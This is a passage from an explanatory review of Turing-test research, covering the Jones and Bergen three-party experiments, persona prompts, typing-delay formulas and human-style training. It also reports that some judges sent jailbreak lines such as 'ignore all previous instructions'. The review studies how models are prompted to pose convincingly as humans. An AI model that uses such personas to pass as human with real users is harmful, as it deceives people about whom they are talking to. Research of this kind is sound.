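Rahimov and colleagues argue more broadly that short, restricted chats force people and machines into the same style and hide weaknesses that a freer conversation would expose, so a model passes only "a very simple version of the Turing test". This is a fair criticism of Human or Not. It is less clear that the five-minute limit held judges back, because many didn't use all the time they had. In the public experiment of 2023, only 30% of games ran the full five minutes and 32% ended in under two. The cap on message length is a more serious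 problem, since it keeps a model from giving the long, well-organised answers that might reveal it.

The two-party format resembles the common situation of chatting with a stranger online, with no second person for comparison. Jones and Bergen expect people to miss even more machines there, because participants in an experiment know they may be talking to one and their only task is to find out.

GPT-4o is the newest model in this series of two-party text experiments. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested speech systems, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that spoken conversation was still much harder for machines. Judges accepted at most 38% of any system's responses as human, compared with 87% for real speakers of English and 70% for real speakers of Chinese. For text, Jones and Bergen moved on to the three-party test, in which the judge had to decide whether GPT-4.5 or a real person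 was the human.

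## What happens when judges compare a model directly with a real person?

The judges who gave GPT-4o its 77% pass rate had no real person to compare it with. In a three-party test, the judge also talks to a real person, which Jones and Bergen expected to make the machine's task harder. Experiments with older models had supported this expectation, with judges identifying the machine about nine times in ten. In the same format, judges then chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games. The difference between the models only partly explains the large gap between these two results.

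### What the second window changes

Suppose a judge asks one witness what they did at the weekend and gets the reply "not much, just chilled". On its own, that could easily come from a person. It seems less convincing if the other witness has just complained about a flat tyre on the way to a cousin's wedding.

The second window also keeps judges from misjudging the odds, as they did in the two-party experiment of 2024. The judge knows that exactly one partner is a machine, so they can't be lenient or suspicious towards both.

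Jones and Bergen also think the two formats support different conclusions. A model that does well in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a human, whereas one that wins half of its three-party games is "indistinguishable from one". The second conclusion is slightly too strong, because a win rate is an average over judges. If half of the judges always caught the machine and the other half always took it for the person, the win rate would be 50%, even though the first group could reliably tell the two apart.

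A direct comparison does not always help the judge, because it magnifies whatever difference the judge perceives, including one that favours the machine. At GPT-4's d' of 0.34 in the 2024 experiment, an unbiased judge facing even odds would be right about 57% of the time with one window and 60% with two. GPT-4.5 seemed more human than people did, with a d' of −0.86, so the same judge would be wrong about 67% of the time with one window and 73% with two.

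The comparison costs time as well, since the judge has to divide the same five minutes between two conversations.

### Two early failures

In 2025 Restrepo Echavarría reported ten trials with ChatGPT-4, each with a different judge, and nine of the judges identified the machine. Giunti (2025) examines how the trials worked in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*. Five trials involved teachers and five undergraduates. The judge chatted over WhatsApp with one witness and then with the other. ChatGPT-4 had a single prompt throughout. The time limit was seven minutes, although Giunti finds the description of it unclear.

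Restrepo Echavarría then asked the judges how they had identified the machine. They said, in effect, that its replies were more intelligent than the person's. ChatGPT had reportedly outscored 99.9% of people on a verbal IQ test, and it failed because its replies revealed that ability.

With only ten trials, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Giunti disputes the broader conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test, and he is right about this. Ten trials with one prompt can show that a particular set-up failed, but not what the model would do with different instructions.

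Temtsin and colleagues reported the second failure, also in 2025. They objected that the studies claiming a pass had not followed Turing's instructions, so they ran a three-party game close to his text, with GPT-4-Turbo as the machine and no time limit. Jones and Bergen cite both experiments as finding detection rates above 90%, though Restrepo Echavarría's figure is exactly 90%.

### How Jones and Bergen ran their test

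Jones and Bergen released their first results as a preprint in March 2025 and published the work, with an additional experiment, in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They first tested seven language models and five prompts in an exploratory study, in which GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and the persona prompt performed best. The published win rates come from new games, so picking the best performers doesn't inflate them.

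The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited two groups. The first was 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, who received course credit. After analysing their games, the researchers repeated the experiment with 158 paid participants from Prolific, whose average age was 39.

Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, in random order. At the start of a round, the software paired two people who were waiting online and added an AI witness. The judge saw a screen split into two chats and sent the first message in each. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. Nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters at a time. As in the 2024 experiment, the software delayed the AI's replies so that their speed wouldn't reveal which witness was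 the AI.

Judges could stop at any point within five minutes. They then chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence on a slider, and wrote their reasons. They never learned whether they were right. The typical conversation contained eight messages, about four from each side, and lasted a little over four minutes. Players exchanged about as many messages in the two-minute chats of Human or Not.

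Over their four rounds, every judge met one AI witness from each of four groups:

- ELIZA or GPT-4o, as baselines
- GPT-4.5 or LLaMa with the plain prompt
- LLaMa with the persona prompt
- GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt

Because of this arrangement, the models with a persona played about twice as many games as the others. GPT-4o had only the plain prompt. Both prompts included facts that the human players would know, such as the current psychology courses for the undergraduates and the rate of pay for the Prolific group, so a question about this term's classes would not automatically expose the model.

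### Who won the games

After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the human. The rates for both groups together, and the bottom row, come from adding up the published counts. (Those counts give 447 undergraduate games, while the paper's description of its methods gives 445.)

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
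|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69.2% of 107 | 75.5% of 147 | 72.8% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45.4% of 108 | 64.7% of 139 | 56.3% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26.4% of 53 | 47.1% of 70 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 27.7% of 65 | 42.1% of 76 | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% of 60 | 27.4% of 73 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 16.7% of 54 | 25.4% of 71 | 21.6% |
| All machines | 39.1% of 447 | 52.8% of 576 | 46.8% |

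Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human more often than they picked the real person, and the difference was statistically significant. LLaMa with the same prompt achieved this only with the Prolific group. Undergraduates picked it slightly less often than the real person, but that difference wasn't significant.

With the plain prompt, both models clearly failed with the undergraduates. Their results with the Prolific group were not significantly below 50%, so they technically passed there under the rule. But a small sample can miss a real shortfall, and this group played only 70 games with LLaMa and 76 with GPT-4.5. The 95% interval for GPT-4.5 runs from about 31% to 53%. In the two groups combined, each model fell well short of 50%.

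Jones and Bergen found that neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt was significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in either group. GPT-4o seems to have been no more convincing than ELIZA. For GPT-4.5, this is probably another case of too few games, since combining the groups gives it 35.5% against ELIZA's 23.3% (p ≈ 0.03).

GPT-4o had a pass rate of 77% in the two-party test but a win rate of only 21.6% in the three-party test. It had a persona prompt only in the two-party test, and that difference is enough to account for the drop, even if the three-party format is not much harder. When GPT-4o had no persona, Rathi and colleagues' transcript readers called it human only 30% of the time. If they called about 70% of real people human, that corresponds to a three-party win rate of about 23%, close to the actual rate.

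### Students against paid participants

The undergraduates were better at identifying the human whichever machine they faced. They were right in 61% of all their games, compared with 47% for the Prolific group, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Prolific group scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though some of their games were against ELIZA. However, about half of their games were against a model with the persona prompt.

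Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from what they had in common. A student can ask about places to eat on campus or use the latest slang and see whether the witness understands. A Prolific participant has less shared knowledge to test, because the other person could be any age and live hundreds of miles away. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in more than two-thirds of its games.

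The students may have been sharper judges, or they may have been easier to recognise as human. The design can't separate these explanations because judges and human witnesses always came from the same group. In this format, the real person's performance matters as much as the machine's. An experiment in which students judged Prolific witnesses and Prolific participants judged student witnesses could separate the two effects.

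Differences between individuals within each group explained little. Knowledge of language models, frequent chatbot use and age did not consistently predict who would do well. Undergraduates who thought they had been accurate tended to be right, but Prolific participants' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their results.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

An obvious objection is that five minutes is too short. The first two experiments provide some evidence for this, since judges were right more often in longer games against LLaMa. They were wrong more often in longer games against ELIZA, but judges decided when to stop, so they may have ended games early when ELIZA was easy to identify and continued when they were struggling.

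Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, each of whom played two rounds as judge and two as witness. After exclusions, 396 games remained. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 as the closest replacement, along with LLaMa and ELIZA. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

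| AI witness | 5 minutes, Prolific | 15 minutes, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (5 minutes) or GPT-5 (15 minutes), persona prompt | 75.5% of 147 | 59.3% of 150 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 64.7% of 139 | 55.6% of 151 |
| ELIZA | 27.4% of 73 | 16.8% of 95 |

Judges identified ELIZA 83% of the time but again did no better than chance against the two language models. GPT-5 did slightly better than the real people, but the difference was only just significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests (p = 0.05). LLaMa also did better than people, but that difference could be due to chance.

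Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce their original findings. That is a fair conclusion about passing, because neither model fell below 50% when the time was tripled, but the extra time may still have mattered. LLaMa's win rate was 55.6% in the longer games and 56.3% in the five-minute games, but the earlier figure includes undergraduates. Among Prolific participants alone, LLaMa's win rate fell by nine percentage points and ELIZA's by nearly eleven. Either drop could easily be chance on its own (p is about 0.1 for each), but the two together are harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.02).

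This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people at different times, and the judges in the second played half as many games. Within the 15-minute experiment, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Still, ten more minutes could plausibly improve judges' accuracy by about ten points, which would mean that the five-minute win rates somewhat overstate how well these models pass as human in longer conversations. The 16-point drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is weaker evidence about the effect of time, because the model changed too.

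### Why the early tests caught the machine

The early failures and the later passes differ in model, prompt, time, judges and how the judges prepared. Jones and Bergen assigned models and prompts at random, so their data can separate the effects of those two factors, but the effects of the others are harder to separate.

The prompt had the larger effect. With the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate was 37 points higher than with the plain prompt, and LLaMa's was 18 points higher. In the same experiment, undergraduates identified GPT-4o with the plain prompt in 45 of 54 games, or 83%. Ten judges with that accuracy would get nine or ten games right almost half the time, so Restrepo Echavarría's result is consistent with this one. In both experiments, judges usually identified an older model that lacked a convincing persona.

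In *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test*, a UC San Diego press release about the study, Jones says it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans. It may be easy once somebody knows which prompt works. But the plain prompt already included the information that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge, and the models couldn't work out how to do that without further instructions.

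The choice of model mattered too. With the same plain prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and LLaMa's was 17 points higher. Both gaps are too large to be explained by chance. Release date doesn't fully explain them either, because LLaMa and GPT-4o both date from 2024.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were about equally convincing, with win rates of 36% and 38%, but with the persona GPT-4.5 led by 17 points. How the two models compare therefore depends on the prompt. Because a detection rate reflects both the model and its prompt, it is harder to use as a measure of progress in the models themselves.

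Temtsin and colleagues let their judges continue for as long as they liked, which probably explains part of the high detection rate they found. But if ten extra minutes raise detection by about ten points, time alone is unlikely to turn a model that wins most of its games into one that judges nearly always catch. Restrepo Echavarría's judges also had only seven minutes, not much more than the standard five.

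Differences between judges may also have affected the results. The 14-point gap between students and Prolific participants shows that results can vary a good deal with the people taking part. Temtsin and colleagues' judges detected GPT-4-Turbo more often than Jones and Bergen's judges detected ELIZA, which was 77% of the time in five minutes and 83% in fifteen. This is weak evidence that Temtsin and colleagues had far more careful judges, because some people pick ELIZA as the human precisely because it doesn't sound like a modern AI. A fluent, well-informed model with no persona can be easier to recognise.

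Nobody has compared trained and untrained judges on the same models, or given GPT-4-Turbo the persona prompt in a game without a time limit. The evidence shows that a better prompt and a better model can turn a failure into a pass in five-minute games with ordinary judges. It doesn't show whether the judges who caught GPT-4-Turbo would also have caught GPT-4.5 with its persona.

### What these judges were not

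Jones and Bergen recruited lay people, and they suggest that experts in AI or psychology might be able to tell the difference reliably. Participants who said they knew more about language models did no better, but this is only weak evidence against that suggestion, because they were lay people rating their own knowledge. The data also can't show whether a few judges were exceptionally good, because each judge in the five-minute experiments played only four games, each against a different kind of AI witness. If every judge had average accuracy against each kind, about 17 of the 284 would still be expected to get all four right.

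The judges also had no reward for being right and no feedback to learn from. Jones and Bergen propose adding both, to see whether people try harder for a reward and whether they improve with practice. The number of games a judge had played was related to accuracy among the Prolific participants but not among the undergraduates, though four games without feedback are a poor test of whether people can learn.

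The 15-minute experiment kept the limit of 300 characters per message, or roughly 50 words, so the models never had to stay in character over long answers. Jones and Bergen think games lasting an hour or more might be more demanding. They also want to test people from other populations, who bring different assumptions to a chat, because their undergraduates all came from one Californian university. Segersven and Henttonen have since run the three-party test in Finland, with judges and witnesses writing in Finnish.

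## Why do judges pick the model over the person?

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Explaining why judges preferred the model requires knowing what the persona's instructions made it do and what judges took as signs of a human.

### A 19-year-old with little to say

In the persona prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model to play an introverted 19-year-old who follows internet culture, uses slang, keeps replies under about five words and doesn't know very much. Most of these instructions stop the model from answering at length, politely and correctly, as it normally does. Judges can also attribute thin answers to introversion, much as they could attribute Eugene Goostman's ignorance to his age. Such short replies also leave little room for factual errors or odd phrasing.

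The recent news and local facts can't account for the gap between the two prompts, because the plain prompt included them too.

The character was at least as persuasive to people close to its own age. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 41 points among the undergraduates, who were about 21, and by 33 points among the Prolific participants, whose average age was 39. LLaMa gained 19 and 18 points, respectively. These results don't support the explanation that the character worked because the Prolific participants had little idea of how teenagers type.

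GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang, while the human witnesses had no character to play. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people given the same instructions would have matched the model. An experimenter could test this by giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses. If judges then picked the coached people over the uncoached ones about 70% of the time, most of GPT-4.5's advantage would come from the character.

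The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* confuses this prompt with an older one. It attributes the result to instructions to spell badly, skip punctuation and never use a full sentence when a word or two would do. The lines it quotes come from "Dragon", which Jones and Bergen wrote for GPT-4 in 2023. Dragon's character is young and sassy, found the game through TikTok, swears occasionally, may flatter or tease the judge, and isn't really trying to convince anyone that it is human. The later character is more withdrawn, but both are informal, terse and ignorant of many things, so the article is right that the model had to hide some of its abilities.

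### Typing at human speed

To stop a model's speed from giving it away, Jones and Bergen in 2023 delayed each of its messages by

1 + 0.3 × n + Γ(2.5, 0.25) seconds

where n is the number of characters in the reply. The 1 is a fixed pause before anything can appear. The 0.3 seconds per character stands for typing and works out at 200 characters a minute, or about 40 words, which is an ordinary speed for a person. The last term is a random pause from a gamma distribution, which is never negative and produces many short pauses and a few longer ones. If 0.25 is the distribution's scale, the pause averages about 0.6 seconds. Without it, two replies of the same length would always take exactly the same time.

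With this formula, the reply "nah just chilling" takes about 7 seconds. A 150-character reply takes about 47 seconds, and one at the 300-character limit takes a minute and a half, nearly a third of a five-minute game. In the three-party experiments, the delay also depended on the length of the judge's previous message, presumably to allow for reading time.

The delay seems to have worked. Judges in 2023 sometimes cited slow replies as a reason for calling a witness human, and they did so about equally often for people and machines. But the delay also penalises a talkative model, so part of the persona's advantage could come from keeping the conversation moving.

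The transcript readers in the study by Rathi and colleagues provide a check on this, because they had no information about timing. The share who called GPT-4o human still varied with the prompt. It was 30% with a minimal prompt, 64% with a sarcastic, moody character, and 84% with a prompt called TikTok, which asked for informal writing and mistakes.

### Small changes, large effects

An informal character helps, but a good one is not easy to write. In small experiments in 2023, Jones and Bergen changed only one thing about a GPT-4 witness at a time. More spelling and grammar mistakes generally helped. Dragon, a prompt with instructions to make some mistakes, had a pass rate of 50%, while a version with instructions to make only a few had a pass rate of 35% in 57 games.

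Jones and Bergen also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model chooses less likely words. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 reduced Dragon's pass rate from 50% to 30%. The same change to a sardonic character made little difference (24% and 23%). They found it hard to say what made a prompt effective, and small edits that helped one prompt did nothing for another.

Some of these gaps are probably exaggerated. The software favoured witnesses that were doing well, so one that started with bad luck might never have played enough games to recover. The cooler version of Dragon played only 80 games, against 855 for the original. Even so, a gap of 20 points is too large to dismiss as noise.

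Nobody could predict which prompt would work, so Jones and Bergen tested five in their exploratory round. The 73% therefore shows that a convincing prompt exists and that a fairly small search can find it. It is much weaker evidence of how GPT-4.5 would do with the first prompt someone wrote.

### Who passes, the model or the prompt's author?

One objection is that if a model needs a person to invent its character, the person who wrote the prompt may be the one passing the test. In their 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen called this "a distinction without a difference". In the journal version, they replaced the phrase with three reasons. All AI systems, including ELIZA, need programming or instructions of some kind. A language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. And developers could in principle train the same behaviour into a model, so that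 it would need no prompt.

The point about trivial failures is correct, but critics can make a stronger objection than the one it addresses. The plain prompt had already dealt with those failures, and the models still lost most of their games.

The comparison with ELIZA doesn't help much either. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's stock phrases, so it is natural to credit him with any wit they have. Whoever writes a persona prompt writes none of the replies and can't know what the judge will ask, so the model has to work out what this particular 19-year-old would say.

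A better way to separate the model's contribution from the prompt's is to keep the prompt and change the model. In 2023, the Dragon prompt did far better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and in the three-party test GPT-4.5 was more convincing than LLaMa with the same persona prompt. If the prompt alone were responsible for passing, it would work about equally well with any competent model. But results also differ when the same model is given different prompts, so the model isn't solely responsible either. Anyone who quotes a win rate should therefore say which prompt was used.

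In the UC San Diego press release, Bergen said that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The plain-prompt results fit this explanation, but a model that knows how to seem human and doesn't do it could also produce them. Developers train chat models to give helpful, complete answers, and the models may keep doing so unless the prompt explicitly overrides that training. Asking a model what would make a chat partner seem human, and then giving it its own advice as a prompt, would help to separate the two explanations. Segersven and Henttonen used model-written prompts in their Finnish test, so newer models may already be better at working out how to seem human. The GPT-5 results can't settle the question, because Jones and Bergen tested that model only with the persona.

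### Training the style into the model

The argument that developers could do without the prompt can be tested by experiment. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained models to sound more human, using the transcripts that Jones and Bergen had released. They started with 1,116 three-party games and kept the 557 in which both conversations had at least 50 words. The original judges had been right in 54.6% of these.

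Hasan and colleagues gave both conversations from each game to GPT-5 and asked which witness was human and why. GPT-5 was right 64.8% of the time and produced many overlapping reasons, which the researchers condensed into 32 traits, such as keeping replies brief and casual. GPT-5 then rated every witness from 1 to 5 on each trait. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, found the weights that best separated people from machines. The researchers kept the 16 traits with the largest weights and added them up:

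score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆

Here a is the rating for a trait, w is its weight and b is a constant. The score classified 77% of witnesses correctly in cross-validation, which tests the weights on games left out when fitting them. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the traits came from the same games.

Brevity had by far the largest weight, at 1.37. Typos and uneven punctuation had a weight of 0.71, and lower-case typing 0.47. Several traits that sound human had negative weights, including playful humour (−0.31), natural follow-up questions (−0.43) and idiomatic phrasing (−0.73). A negative weight means that, among witnesses with similar ratings on the other traits, those who showed more of that trait were more likely to be machines. Even slang had a slightly negative weight. Many of the machines had been given a character who uses slang, so they may have overused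 it.

The researchers then had eight models generate 12,600 conversations between a patient and a doctor, seven for each of 1,800 invented patients. They scored the conversations and paired higher-scoring ones with lower-scoring ones about the same patient, which gave 7,175 pairs. They trained seven open models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred text more probable and the rejected text less probable. Scores rose for every model, and larger models did not clearly gain more than smaller ones.

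To see whether people noticed, Hasan and colleagues recruited 69 participants to play a doctor and chat side by side with two "patients", both chatbots. If a participant was certain which one was more human-like, that chatbot got a full win. A "likely" verdict counted as three-quarters of a win, and a tie as half. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer, had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 53.6% for the untrained version and 34.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

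These rates may make the training look more effective than it was, because both versions of Qwen gained many of their points against GPT-4o-mini. The paper also gives Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict results between opponents. The trained version is rated 37 points above its base, so people should prefer it to the base about 55% of the time. The published counts imply 108 direct comparisons between the two, too few to confidently distinguish 55% from an even split.

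The experiment also leaves the question about prompts partly open. Training can probably move some of the required style from the prompt into the model, but the experiment doesn't show that a trained model could pass with no character to play. Both chatbots still received a persona prompt with the patient's life story and illness, and no judge compared a chatbot with a real person. The ratings for brevity also varied less after training, so the model's replies became more uniform in length and tone, which an attentive judge might learn to notice.

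### What judges ask

Jones and Bergen classified what judges did in the five-minute games, often placing a game in more than one category. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about a witness's day, job or other personal details. They asked about social and emotional qualities, such as opinions, humour and feelings, in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% and tested its awareness of its surroundings in 13%. They tested knowledge and reasoning, the subject of most of Turing's sample questions, in only 12%.

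The popular questions suit the persona well, because a bored teenager can answer "what are you up to today?" in three words without raising suspicion. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least associated with correct verdicts. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from vast amounts of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily imitate a person describing these experiences.

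Judges were most accurate in games where they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words. They also did well when they tried to jailbreak the model, which means overriding its instructions with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions". These methods suit a three-party test because a judge can send the same message to both witnesses. A person will usually be puzzled or annoyed, whereas a model may try to be helpful or follow the new instruction.

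But few judges tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the methods work or whether sharper judges happened to choose them. A judge might also already be suspicious before typing something odd. In the 2023 experiment, judges who accused a witness of being an AI were often right, probably because they had already noticed something.

Advice about what to ask also goes out of date quickly. Questions about human experiences were among the most successful in Jones and Bergen's 2023 sample of 783 games, but among the least successful in the later experiment. Switching to a language other than English or raising a specialised subject worked well in 2023 too. Judges reasoned that a random stranger was unlikely to share their unusual background, so a witness that could follow along was probably a machine. Dragon's instructions already counter this strategy, because the character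 is bad at maths and knows only the languages it speaks.

Knowledge questions seem to have become less common too, falling from 23% of games in the 2023 sample to 12%. That would fit a growing belief that knowledge no longer separates people from machines. But the comparison is rough, because small talk rose from 27% to 61%, which suggests that the researchers also classified the games differently.

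### What judges notice

After each game, judges explained their verdicts. In the three-party experiments, 27% of the reasons concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or more "humanly" language, and 23% concerned the interaction, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many judges could offer only a gut feeling. Participants in the HAL experiment gave similar answers. Of the 55 who described how they decided, 22 mentioned brevity, 18 mentioned marks of AI writing such as long dashes, and 14 said they went by intuition.

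Style is a poor guide to whether someone is human, because a prompt can easily make a model use slang and abbreviations. In 2023, judges often cited an informal tone as their reason for calling a machine human, but they rarely gave that reason for real people. They were more likely to call real people human because of a plausible backstory.

Judges also disagree about which style seems human. Some identified machines because they were too formal, wordy or correct, and others because they were too informal, short or unconvincingly bad at spelling. Jones and Bergen conclude that no single style will convince everybody. But a model only has to convince more judges than the person beside it does, and that person may well write in careful, punctuated sentences that some judges find too formal.

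Judges do share many assumptions. Rathi and colleagues measured agreement among their transcript readers using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.54, although the readers were right only 60% of the time. People who were guessing would have no reason to agree. The readers seem to have had similar ideas about how a human writes, and GPT-4o with the TikTok prompt fitted those ideas better than the human witnesses did.

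Jones and Bergen essentially explain GPT-4.5's result by saying that judges can't observe humanness directly, so they compare each witness with their idea of a person and their idea of an AI. A witness can win by fitting the first idea or by not fitting the second. ELIZA sometimes won just by not seeming like an AI. One judge thought an AI wouldn't be "so rude", and another picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic. GPT-4.5 could win both ways because the persona made it sound like a casual young person and suppressed the usual signs of a chatbot.

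The reasons that most often accompanied correct verdicts had more to do with how witnesses handled questions and what they didn't know than with style. One such reason was that a witness always answered a question by asking one back. Judges also did well when they judged a witness human because it "didn't know something that any AI should know" or had made an error. This fits the persona's limited knowledge, since a model that answers everything correctly makes judges suspicious.

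However, those averages cover every machine, including ELIZA and the models with the plain prompt. A model with the plain prompt would probably feign ignorance less often, so much of the missing-knowledge cue's accuracy may come from machines that were already easy to catch. The cue could be far less useful against GPT-4.5 with its persona. To know whether a cue helps, we would need its accuracy against each machine separately, and the rarer cues probably didn't come up in enough games to measure this.

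### Does knowledge or practice help?

In the 2023 experiment, the link between people's knowledge of language models and their accuracy came mostly from the difference between those with no knowledge and those with at least some. Knowledge was one of five personal characteristics that Jones and Bergen tested, and a simple correction for five tests would raise its p-value from 0.012 to 0.06. How often people used chatbots made no difference to their accuracy.

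Jones and Bergen did not find this link in their later experiments, and Rathi and colleagues did not find it among their readers. People who know nothing about language models have presumably become rarer since 2023, so the difference in knowledge that mattered then may have largely disappeared.

Judges may also rate their own knowledge highly without knowing what current models can imitate. Segersven and Henttonen think their model had an advantage partly because its abilities didn't match what the Finnish judges believed an AI could reproduce. Somebody who learned to recognise chatbots in 2023 might feel well informed and still look for the wrong signs.

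The 2023 evidence that practice helps looks stronger at first, because judges who had played more games identified both people and machines more accurately. Greater suspicion alone would not explain this, since a more suspicious judge would catch more machines but also mistake more people for machines.

But judges also faced different machines as they played more games. Dragon, the hardest to catch, played 709 of its 855 games against first-time judges. The next most frequent GPT-4 witness, which had a pass rate of only 31%, played 87 of its 446 games against them. Judges therefore tended to meet the most convincing machine first and easier ones later, which would raise their accuracy even if they learned nothing. Jones and Bergen describe an analysis that allows for differences between judges, but they don't mention adjusting for the witness.

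We can partly correct for this by looking at Dragon alone. Judges caught it in 49% of first games and, by our calculation from the published figures, about 57% of later ones. They recognised real people in 63% of first games and about 68% of later ones. Both rates rose, as we would expect if practice helps, but the increases are modest, and people who enjoyed the game or were good at it may have been more likely to keep playing.

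Other studies have found no general benefit from practice. Rathi and colleagues' readers judged 50 transcripts each without improving. They received no feedback during the experiment, so they couldn't learn which of their assumptions were wrong. Rahimov and colleagues claim that judges in Jones and Bergen's work became worse over time, and treat this as a sign of a badly run test. The published results don't show a consistent decline, and each judge played four games, which left little time for one.

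There is more support for Jones and Bergen's suggestion that a shared background helped the undergraduates do better than the Prolific participants. Prolific participants more often asked about emotions or tried to make witnesses say something taboo, while undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the undergraduates did better with all but one of the strategies. We would expect such a broad advantage if they could recognise a fellow student from small details of an answer.

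Rathi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a conversation is easier to interpret for people who share a background with its participants. In an earlier study, their readers were 16 points less accurate than the original judges, who came from a different population. When the researchers drew both groups from the same student population, the gap shrank to 4 points, and the readers agreed with the original verdicts in 68% of cases instead of 55%. Other differences between the two studies could also have contributed.

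None of these judges had been selected for skill or trained to detect machines. Rahimov and colleagues want judges to take a quiz beforehand and earn a bonus for good performance. A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) goes further, with a first phase to identify the best judges and a second that tests the machines against only those people.

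Finding these judges would take many games. By the usual calculation, a judge who is right 75% of the time needs to play about 29 games before a test has an 80% chance of distinguishing them from somebody who is guessing. At five minutes a game, that is nearly two and a half hours per judge. Shorter trials would select some people who were just lucky. If 100 judges guessed in 20 games each, about two would get at least 15 right. The second phase therefore has to use new games to separate the skilled judges from the lucky ones, whose accuracy would fall back to 50%.

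Training judges could be quicker than selecting skilled ones if a few techniques account for most of the skill. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn the methods associated with accurate verdicts, such as jailbreaking. Randomly assigning some judges to use these methods would also show whether the methods improve accuracy or better judges simply prefer them.

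## Has the difference between human and machine text gone, or do judges miss it?

When judges do no better than guessing, the model may write so much like a person that the transcript holds no clue to its source. Or the transcript may hold a clue that the judges overlook or take as evidence for the wrong source. Zhao and colleagues call missing information a failure of encoding and unused information a failure of readout. A detection rate can't separate the two, because either can leave judges at chance. Training judges, selecting better ones or using a program can help only if the information is there.

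### What a judge's score can prove

Statisticians use the total variation distance, or TV, to measure how much two sources of text differ. A property, such as containing a spelling mistake, may be more common in texts from one source than in texts from the other. TV is the largest such difference in frequency for any property, however complicated. If 50% of people's answers contain a spelling mistake and 10% of a model's do, TV is at least 0.4. It is 0 if the two sources produce every possible text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

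TV limits how well anyone can do in a paired test, where the judge sees one human text and one machine text. We can treat the judge as giving each text a score for how human it seems and picking the higher one. The chance that the human text gets the higher score is called the AUC (the "area under the curve"), and here it is the same as the judge's accuracy. The limit is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The curve plots the share of human texts that score above a cut-off against the share of machine texts that do, for every possible cut-off. Scoring above a cut-off is a property of a text, so the two shares cannot differ by more than TV. The curve therefore cannot rise above a line that starts at a height of TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula.

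Turning the formula round gives the smallest TV that is compatible with a judge's accuracy:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − accuracy))

If a judge labels 75% of pairs correctly, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least 0.29. With 50% accuracy, we know only that TV is at least 0, which is true of any two sources, so we can't tell from chance-level accuracy whether the texts are alike.

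When judges are reliably wrong, their verdicts still show that human and machine text differ. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 72.8% of Jones and Bergen's live games, so reversing their verdicts would identify it with 72.8% accuracy. If we treat the two conversations in a game as independent, the total variation distance (TV) between GPT-4.5's conversations and people's was at least 0.26.

### Written answers to short stories

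Zhao and colleagues measured how much information a set of texts contained about their source and how well judges used it. The texts came from Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read a short account of, for example, a lie or an ironic remark and explain a character's behaviour in writing. The researchers kept only fully correct answers, so that a misunderstanding of the story couldn't reveal the source. They paired each model answer with a person's answer to the same story, giving 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people read one pair. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's.

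To see how the human and machine texts differed, the researchers measured 12 features of each answer, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. They then fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two answers in each pair. This simple classifier had an accuracy of 0.983 with GPT-4 (about 2 mistakes in 119 pairs) and 0.925 with GPT-5 (about 9 in 120).

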